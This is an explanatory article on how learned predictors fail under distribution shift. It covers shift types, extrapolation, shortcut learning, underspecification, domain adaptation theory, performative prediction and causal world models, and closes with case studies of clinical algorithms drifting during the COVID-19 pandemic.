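# How learned predictors and language models fail when the world changes: distribution shift and unprecedented events

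## What is distribution shift, and what makes an event unprecedented?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a statistical or machine-learning model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, an email filter trained on last year's spam has to sort this year's, and a flood model fitted to sixty years of records has to predict next winter's floods. Most such mismatches are small and go unnoticed. The extreme case is an unprecedented event, whose kind or size is absent from the training data, though "unprecedented" covers several situations that have little in common.

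A predictor is a function f that takes inputs x (the amount, time and place of a card purchase, say) and returns a forecast of an outcome y (fraud or no fraud). Nobody writes f by hand. Engineers collect past pairs of x and y, choose a flexible family of functions and a loss L that grows as the forecast gets worse, and let an algorithm adjust f until the average loss on the examples is low. What they really want to be low is the expected loss over cases still to come, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write in this form:

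R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

Here p(x, y) is the joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of input x and outcome y occurs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, R is the probability of an error.

A flexible enough function can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new cases. Engineers therefore hold some examples back and test f on those. If the held-out cases are independent draws from p(x, y), their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R. With 10,000 cases and a measured accuracy of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. This guarantee requires no understanding of why the predictor works, but it applies only to the p that produced the held-out cases. If new cases come from a different distribution q(x, y), the relevant error rate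 is the same integral with q in place of p, which the test did not measure. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) points out that textbook methods assume that the conditions of training and use match, or that the mismatch makes no difference.

### Which part of the distribution moves

Any joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) takes as the basis for sorting shifts:

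p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y given the inputs x, and p(x | y) is the distribution of the inputs for a given outcome.

In covariate shift ("covariate" means an input in statistics), p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues include the example of a model that estimates lung-cancer risk from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes the number of heavy smokers but not the risk associated with any given habit. A model that already estimates this risk correctly for every habit doesn't need to be changed.

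In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. This is the natural assumption when the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but patients have much the same symptoms as before. The best decision rule still changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with two classes and a single input, which follows a bell curve with variance 0.5, centered at −1.5 for one class and +1.5 for the other. When the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. If the class centered at +1.5 rises to 80% of cases and nothing else changes, the best line moves to about −0.23.

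In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same x now goes with a different y. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider it the hardest of the standard types of shift. When it happens over time, researchers usually call it concept drift.

The terminology is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some authors define covariate shift by an unchanged p(y | x) and others by a changed one. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) notes that label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", and that critics consider pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks. Real changes tend to be mixtures of these types. The standard terms are still used, however, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them unaltered to recent large general-purpose models.

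Distribution shift can also occur without any change in the world. A lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it accepted, so a model trained on them faces a different population as soon as the lender uses it to screen all applicants. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and it can produce any of the shifts above, depending on how the selection worked.

### A fraud detector that fails in two ways

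Suppose 1% of all purchases are fraudulent, and a bank's detector catches 90% of the fraudulent purchases and flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 purchases, it flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and 990 of the 99,000 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged purchases that are fraudulent, is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. The cases that follow change one part of this example at a time.

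| Per 100,000 purchases | Frauds flagged | Honest purchases flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% |
| Honest buyers behave oddly, 5% flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% |
| Fraud falls to 0.2% of purchases | 180 | 998 | 1,178 | 15% |

An analyst who watches only the precision sees the same collapse in both cases. The fall in fraud is label shift, which the bank can correct with arithmetic. The odds that a flagged purchase was fraudulent used to be 900 to 990. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of the new odds of fraud (0.2 to 99.8) to the old (1 to 99) gives new odds of 0.18, or a probability of 15%. The detector still ranks purchases as well as before. The bank needs to learn the new fraud rate, rescale the probabilities and perhaps raise the threshold for a flag.

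The odd behaviour of honest buyers is tempting to file under covariate shift, since behaviour is the input. But p(y | x) has moved too. A large order at three in the morning once pointed to a thief and now often points to an ordinary customer who cannot sleep. With the fraud rate fixed and p(x | honest) altered, this is concept shift on the definition that Moreno-Torres and colleagues give for problems in which the outcome shapes the inputs. Rescaling by the fraud rate does nothing here, because the fraud rate is what it was. The bank needs fresh examples of honest purchases, with the outcomes attached. (Pure covariate shift would look different again: more customers shop abroad, say, and each foreign purchase is exactly as risky as before.)

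The bank can tell the two cases apart by counting flags only if it assumes that nothing else has changed. The count triples in one case and falls by more than a third in the other, but the rise could have a different cause. The original detector would also flag 5.85% of purchases if honest buyers had not changed and fraud had risen to about 5.4% of purchases, and then 84% of the flags would be right instead of 15%. Tasche (2023) states the general point that joint distributions that agree on the inputs cannot be told apart from the inputs alone. An analyst without outcomes therefore has to assume something about what stayed fixed. Otherwise, someone has to find out which of the flagged purchases were fraud.

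### Drift, breaks and the edge of the data

Changes over time also differ in pace. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018), an econometrics paper, allows for gradual, smooth and recurrent changes in the relation between predictor and outcome, as well as discrete jumps, which it considers arguably the most common case in practice. A regime change is a lasting jump, after which the process generating a time series no longer works as it did. At first, it may look just like a one-off extreme value after which the old process resumes. The paper also describes how forecasts can fail when the relation holds but the outcome becomes more volatile, so that the inputs account for less of what happens.

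Whether the new inputs lie within the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs it can produce, matters more than how fast the change happens. Inside the support, covariate shift only changes how often inputs appear, so the training data include examples of everything, though perhaps few of what has become common. Outside the support, the training data include no examples, but the predictor still returns a number, and a user can't tell from the number alone that it is a guess. Concept shift is also hard to define there, because it compares p(y | x) with q(y | x) at the same x, and no comparison is possible if training never produced that x. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) therefore calls the usual definitions ill-defined when supports differ and proposes comparing pairs of different inputs instead.

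In practice, the line between new and familiar cases is unclear. When a model has hundreds of inputs, nearly every case differs in some way from all the training data. It matters more whether the training data include cases that are similar in the relevant respects, and often nobody knows which respects are relevant.

### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People call an event unprecedented when a value goes beyond the record, but this depends on which record they use. In April 2024 Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for its region, yet two learned weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The proposed explanation is that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. In *Predicting Beyond Training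 Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish this transfer between regions, "translocation", from extrapolation to events seen nowhere in the training data. Researchers disagree about how well learned models extrapolate. *Beyond the record* (2026) accepts that relations learned from finite samples may not hold in conditions never observed, but disputes the claim that AI weather models generally fail in them.

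An event can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Hurricanes often move north over the Atlantic, but Hurricane Sandy in 2012 made a unique turn to the west and struck the East Coast of the United States. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took an ordinary storm, Fiona of 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes to its starting conditions that would send it along a similar path. They found some, and the simulated storm was deeper than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The result depends on the weather model being right about a kind of storm that nobody has observed, but it suggests that small changes to an ordinary storm may be enough to produce an extraordinary one.

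The rules can also change. Suppose a central bank has held its currency at a fixed rate for years and one morning lets it float. The inputs a model received the evening before may all have been ordinary, with no value out of range and no odd combination, but their relationship to the exchange rate has changed. A longer record of the fixed rate would only have made the model more confident that the rate would hold.

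### Unpredictable or only mispredicted

A gray swan is an event that is physically or logically foreseeable but absent, or nearly absent, from the record. Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, contrast it with a black swan, which comes as a true surprise, so people can only react and recover quickly. Their most striking case is the Persian Gulf, where nobody has ever recorded a tropical cyclone, so a predictor that learned only from past Gulf cyclones would have no examples. They instead used the physics of cyclones and observations of the surrounding climate to simulate 3,100 storms that threaten Dubai. The strongest had winds of 115 metres per second, compared with 87 for Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, which they give as the highest intensity observed anywhere when they wrote. They estimated the yearly chance of a surge of about 4 metres at Dubai to be roughly 1 in 10,000.

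A forecast can fail because the event was unpredictable or because the model predicted it badly. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026) separates intrinsic predictability, the upper limit that the data place on any model's performance, from realised predictability, which is what a particular model achieves on data it was not fitted to. Forecast accuracy measures only realised predictability, so a large error does not show that the upper limit was low.

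The ceiling is hard to find. Analysts estimate it from past observations, and *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) warns that a regime shift between the training and test stretches of a series can disrupt the relationship between these estimates and later forecast errors. A forecaster who knows some of the relevant physics may also beat any ceiling estimated from the series alone. It is more workable to check whether an alternative method, using only information available at the time, did better on the same cases. If one did, the model mispredicted; otherwise, the event may have been unpredictable, or nobody may have tried the right method yet.

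For Cairns, Australia, an earlier study statistically extended the historical record and estimated that the storm surge with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year was about 2.3 metres. Lin and Emanuel used physics-based simulations and got about 3.5 metres. They report that geological traces of ancient floods agree better with the higher figure, though they cite a personal communication for this. If the higher figure is right, the record-based estimate was more than a metre too low, even though physics-based simulation was available and could estimate the surge.

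### How to score a forecast

A single outcome rarely settles whether a probability was any good, so forecasters look at many. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Formally, for every value p that the forecaster states,

P(y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days. These forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 140 of those days. If it rains on only 110, or 55%, the forecaster was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

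Calibration alone is cheap. Where it rains on a third of days, someone who says "one third" every day is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. The Brier score also rewards telling the days apart. For one forecast it is

(p − y)²

with y = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and analysts average it over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a permanent 50% always scores 0.25. Take 90 days, 30 of them rainy. The forecaster who always says one third averages 0.22. Another says 80% on 30 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. Both are calibrated, but the second averages 0.11.

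The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives a rare disaster its true probability from one who rules it out. If the true chance is 1%, their expected scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100, a difference that is hard to detect in an average over ordinary questions.

For numerical outcomes such as rainfall or case counts, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes the Brier score of the forecast "the outcome will be at most z" and adds it up over every threshold z:

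CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than z, and the bracketed term is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are again better, and the score has the same units as the outcome. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10 and 20 millimetres of rain. If 20 fall, the forecast is off by 0.5 at each threshold between 10 and 20, so the score is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 millimetres. If 40 fall, the forecast is also off by 1 at each threshold between 20 and 40, because it ruled out more than 20 millimetres. This adds 20, for a total of 22.5 millimetres. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

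### Language models and the training cutoff

A language model is a predictor of text. Developers train a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. It can state how likely a government is to fall by June, generating the probability as it would any other text, and that probability can be scored like a person's. The model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, because people go on writing about any given month for years. A question tests forecasting if it was settled after the cutoff and no search tool supplies the answer, whereas one settled earlier may test only the model's memory. A user or a search tool can give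 the model text about later events, but this does not change its parameters, which still reflect the world up to the cutoff.

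## Why does an accurate predictor fail when its world changes?

Two predictors that agree on all the cases the training distribution produces get the same score on a held-out test from that distribution, even if they disagree on other cases. A good score therefore doesn't show how well a predictor will handle cases outside that distribution. The score can also go out of date when people change their behaviour, sometimes because of the forecast itself.

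### Past the end of the data

Suppose the true relation is y = x², every training example has an x between 0 and 1, and a user asks for a forecast at x = 3. The right answer is 9.

A regression tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average training outcome in each. With ten equal intervals, the last one starts at 0.9 and has an average of about 0.90. It has no upper end, so the tree also predicts about 0.90 at x = 3. Finer intervals bring this prediction closer to 1 but never above it. A ReLU network, a common type of neural network whose units each apply max(0, z) to their input, computes a function made of straight pieces. The curve has height 1 and slope 2 at x = 1, so a network that continues in a straight line from there predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3. A quadratic fitted to the same examples predicts 9.

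All three can be nearly perfect between 0 and 1. The quadratic is the most accurate at x = 3 only because its form happens to match the truth. If y were a share of households, which can't exceed 1, the tree would be about right and the quadratic would forecast 900%. The training examples give no reason to prefer either form, because the two forms' predictions differ only where there are no examples.

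Any ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear, though possibly only far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that two-layer networks become linear quickly. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but ordinary networks behaved the same way in their experiments, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. The slope depends on the training data, so the theorem alone doesn't determine what a particular network will predict.

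Xu and colleagues found that a network of this kind extrapolates well when the true relationship is linear, provided the training examples lie in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They connect this to missing combinations of features. For example, if every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, a network trained on those photos may extrapolate wrongly to a camel on grass.

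### Many functions fit equally well

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on held-out cases from the training distribution but fails on systematically different ones. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to solve this task, namely shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when location was unrelated to category. A convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have learned this shortcut.

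Geirhos and colleagues also describe a shortcut in medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scans. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well with little information about the patient's lungs. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped, because the token would have remained informative.

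D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, consider a wider problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

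where N is the population, S the number of people still susceptible, β the rate of transmission and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference and nothing else.

Suppose infections grow by about 10% a day. This could be because people stay infectious for D = 10 days and each infects β = 0.2 others a day, or because D = 1 and β = 1.1. Both give a growth rate of β − 1/D = 0.1, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But in a city of a million people, about 153,000 are infected at the peak under the first explanation and about 4,300 under the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the prediction depended on the starting value of D in the fitting algorithm, which is an arbitrary choice. The disease didn't change during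 the epidemic, and the model had exactly the right form. More accurate early counts would not have shown which explanation was right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would have.

Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test pictures, the networks were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to its rank on the pixelated one. Still, all of the networks lost more than half their accuracy, and this shared loss was much larger than the differences between seeds,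 so picking the best of the 50 would have helped only a little.

In other cases, the choice among equally good predictors matters more. Researchers built 1,000 genetic predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives of clusters of closely correlated gene variants. All did about equally well on British patients. Their accuracy varied far more widely on patients whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. The researchers also trained BERT, an early language model, several times with different random seeds and measured how similar each version rated sentences about women and sentences about various professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, although all the runs did about equally well on the standard test.

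Underspecification differs from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion that they suspect is cancerous, and one classifier came to rely on the ink. Since the doctor may know things that the photo doesn't show, the most accurate predictor on such photos has to use the ink, and it fails when nobody has drawn any. In this case, relying on the ink both raises accuracy on held-out photos and causes the failure. In an underspecified task, the training procedure may be able to return an equally accurate predictor that also works in the new setting, but the usual test on held-out data can't identify it.

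### What a guarantee would need

An engineer would like to know in advance how high the error could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit for yes-or-no classification. The engineer has examples with outcomes from a source S, where training takes place, and only inputs from a target T, where the predictor will go to work. Training picks a function h from some class H. Apart from a correction for the size of the samples, the error rate on the target satisfies

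ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is the ordinary error rate, which held-out examples estimate.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that functions in the class H can detect. Any two functions in H disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of functions. It doesn't depend on outcomes, so the engineer can estimate it from the inputs alone. In practice, the engineer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does little better than chance, the divergence is small.

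The last term is the combined error of the best single function for both places:

λ = min over all g in H of [ε_S(g) + ε_T(g)]

Suppose a spam filter has an error rate of 2% on its old users' mail, half the divergence between their mail and a new user's is 3 percentage points, and λ is 1%. Then the filter misclassifies at most 6% of the new user's mail. Now suppose newsletters make up 40% of both the old users' mail and the new user's, and the old users treated them as spam while the new user wants them. Any function that judges messages by their content must misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is about 40% and the limit rises to about 45%. Since no function has a combined error below λ, the filter's error on the new user's mail, ε_T(h), is at least λ − ε_S(h), or about 38%.

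The new user's inbox has the same contents in both versions of the story, so, as with the bank's fraud flags, we can't distinguish them from the inputs alone. The new user has to mark some messages because λ includes an error rate on the target. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case for adapting a predictor, which is reasonable for grammar or spelling, where the rules hold across many kinds of text, but much less reasonable in concept shift.

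Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do without such an assumption. In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a line. The source has points at odd multiples of a tiny step, all with outcome 0, and the target has points at even multiples, all with outcome 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the divergence is small for functions that cut the line in two. The shift is also a pure covariate shift, since no point occurs in both sets and so none has changed its outcome. Yet the best cut for the source is wrong about nearly every target point.

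The general proof uses two possible worlds with the same source outcomes and the same target inputs, but opposite outcomes for every target input. An algorithm gets the same data in both, so it can't adjust to the one it is in. Whatever function it returns, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Covariate shift therefore does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, which makes the assumption of covariate shift redundant.

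In practice, outcomes rarely alternate from one point to the next, and an engineer can often rule this out. But doing so relies on an assumption about the problem that doesn't come from the data. Ben-David and colleagues note that almost any pattern of outcomes is consistent with covariate shift, because exact repeats of an input x are so rare.

### When people respond

So far, the predictor has had no effect on what it predicts. Economic relations often change because somebody tries to use them. Suppose unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed on wages:

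unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For decades inflation has averaged 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations finds that unemployment was 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. The central bank reads this and decides to keep inflation at 4% for good. People soon come to expect 4%, the term in brackets goes to zero, and unemployment returns to 5%, where the fitted relation gives 4%. The economist's estimate was correct for the old policy. This is the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect.

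A forecast can also affect the outcome directly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their leading example, a bank forecasts a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data distribution D(θ) now depends on the predictor's parameters θ. The relevant loss is the predictor's loss on the data it helps to produce, which they call its performative risk.

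They illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand in for a loan. Suppose half of all applicants have weak finances. The bank forecasts that each of them will default with probability ½ + θ, and the actual probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the effect of their finances and ε is the strength of the feedback. For the other applicants, the plus signs become minus signs. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, which makes the default rates unrealistically high but the arithmetic easy. The bank starts by forecasting 50% for everyone and then retrains on each round of results.

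| Predictor | Forecast for shaky applicants | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50% | 70% |
| Retrained once | 70% | 74% |
| Retrained twice | 74% | 74.8% |
| After many rounds | 75% | 75% |
| Lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% |

After the first retraining, the bank's forecasts are too low again because its own interest rates have changed the outcome, though the bank could mistake this for a worsening economy. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, meaning that the forecast is the best one for the data it produces. They prove that retraining converges to such a point if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the predictor have only small effects on the data; otherwise, it may never settle.

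But a stable predictor is not necessarily the best one. The lowest performative risk is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. That predictor overstates the risk by almost seven percentage points, yet its average Brier score is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the calibrated predictor at the stable point. It does better because its exaggerated forecasts cause more defaults among the shaky applicants and prevent some among the others, which makes both groups easier to predict. A bank that cared only about the score would therefore have an incentive to use forecasts that cause some customers to default.

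The gap can be much larger than in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable points converge to the predictor with the highest performative risk. Stability has since become easier to guarantee. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning algorithms with low regret, meaning that they do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, lead to a stable mixture of predictors however people respond to forecasts. That mixture may still perform poorly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that influence the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, but it questions whether such predictors have any value.

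### Does adapting require a causal model?

An economist who knew why unemployment had fallen in years of high inflation would not have expected unemployment to stay low. Causal knowledge helps a system cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether it is also necessary.

In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and its payoff depends on both the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible policy's. A shift is an intervention, meaning an outside change to one of the variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A causal model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all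 such interventions and all random mixtures of them, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the causal model of everything that influences the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a river will flood, and the chance of a flood is 80%, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, engineers will hold the water back and prevent a flood. The chance of a flood is now 0.8 × (1 − q), so an agent without regret switches its bet when q passes 0.375. The observer can use this switching point to calculate the original chance, 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The observer can then repeat the exercise with rainfall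 fixed at a high level and at a low one. If the switching point differs between the two, rain affects floods. The observer can therefore work out both the probability and the causal link from the agent's bets, even if the agent never stated either.

The result matters for predictors that learn from x and y alone, because without further assumptions such data can't show which one causes the other. A table of how often cough and infection occur together, however many patients it covers, is equally compatible with infection causing cough and with cough causing infection. If doctors hand out a syrup that suppresses coughs, a predictor should stop treating the absence of a cough as evidence against infection if infection causes cough, but should expect fewer infections if cough causes infection. Richens and Everitt conclude that such adaptation contains a hidden problem of causal discovery.

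The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the environment. This covers ordinary forecasting but excludes the bank whose interest rates cause defaults.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, as otherwise one fixed decision would always do.
- The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe.
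- The agent is told which intervention has taken place.
- A few environments, with probabilities balanced in exactly the wrong way, are exceptions.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents aren't told about interventions and have to infer what has changed through their senses, which are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this. Adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. This answers the objection to their proof that adapting requires a causal model. But they also prove that a good causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, and that result depends on the agent knowing about the change. An agent with a perfect causal model will still bet on a flood if it doesn't know that engineers are holding back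 the river.

The theorem implies that an agent without an adequate causal model must do badly under at least one of the interventions, but not which one, and the agent may do well under all those that occur. The theorem also doesn't show that training a system on many environments will give it a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that a system can't learn one when the training data don't determine the causal structure, and they leave open whether current training methods are sufficient when the data do.

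Later papers relax some of the conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policies of agents that pursue many multi-step goals in one fixed environment must encode an accurate model of how that environment responds to actions. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

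Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces low regret in every task with low average regret and allows the agent to choose partly at random. In the case where the agent can observe everything, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ/c + O(1/n)

where δ is the average regret, n is the number of attempts at an action over which a goal extends, and t and c are constants that depend on how clear-cut the agent's choices are. With n = 1 this guarantees very little, and an agent with only immediate goals may do well without an accurate model. More generally, success on a set of tasks requires only the distinctions that those tasks test.

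Nayebi also proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may save half the patients and harm the other half. A doctor who knows both recovery rates exactly can't tell whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

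### New cases from familiar parts

All of these results allow for a learned predictor to succeed in some new situations. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how large the error can get, and a predictor may still do well when the divergence is large. The impossibility proofs show that success isn't guaranteed without further assumptions, but sometimes those assumptions are true. A new case can also consist of familiar parts, as Hurricane Sandy did.

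Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network could apply what it had learned about legal moves even to positions outside its training distribution.

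Xu and colleagues show more exactly when this can work. The shortest distance to a junction can be found by adding the length of each connecting road to the shortest distance to the neighbouring junction, then taking the minimum. A network can learn to approximate this calculation within the range of its training data, but the approximation fails outside that range. If the designers build in the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it, and the resulting networks predicted well on road maps with sizes, layouts and distances not seen in training. The designers need to know which operation to build in, or find it through a long search. The number of layers can also matter. With units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolates quadratic functions such as y = x² well, but a four-layer network fails because repeated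 squaring produces higher powers.

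## What happened to recommendation, fraud and clinical models in the pandemic?

Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, lockdowns changed how people shopped, paid and saw doctors. Companies and hospitals were using predictors trained on earlier data, and many of these began receiving unfamiliar cases at the same time. The best evidence of what happened comes from hospitals, where researchers could go back to patient records. For shops and banks, most of the evidence is what companies said about their own products.

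### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used algorithm that alerts hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening consequence of infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the model generated alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after it, the model generated alerts for 1,363 of 6,634 patients a day (21%).

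Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some but not all of the increase in the alert rate. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day may have come from an increase in very sick patients, from false alarms about people with COVID-19, or from both.

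Wong and colleagues counted alerts but didn't measure accuracy, so their results can't show whether the model became less accurate. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022), an essay by two hospital researchers, claims that the model could no longer effectively tell sicker patients from healthier ones. That goes beyond the evidence, and the essay concedes that all of the alerts may have been necessary. The inputs had clearly shifted, but finding out whether there was also concept shift would require checking which patients had sepsis.

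Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Across the 24 hospitals, the alert rate was still 23% five weeks after the first case, when the data end. The study didn't test retraining, and a more accurate model might not have been enough. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection.

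### Patients whom an algorithm missed

An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics estimates before each visit how likely the patient is to die within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, it prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 visits and compared the period from January 2019 to February 2020 with June to December 2020.

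Among patients who died within 180 days, the algorithm had flagged 58.8% in the earlier period and 42.3% in the later one (95% confidence intervals of about ±3 and ±5.5 percentage points). This relative fall of 28% is probably the source of New America's claim that the algorithm became 30% less likely to identify a sick patient. These figures use each patient's first visit in each period. When Parikh and colleagues used a randomly chosen visit instead, the share fell from 71.5% to 59.8%, a relative fall of 16%. The algorithm clearly missed a larger share of these patients in the later period, but the size of the change depends on which visits are used.

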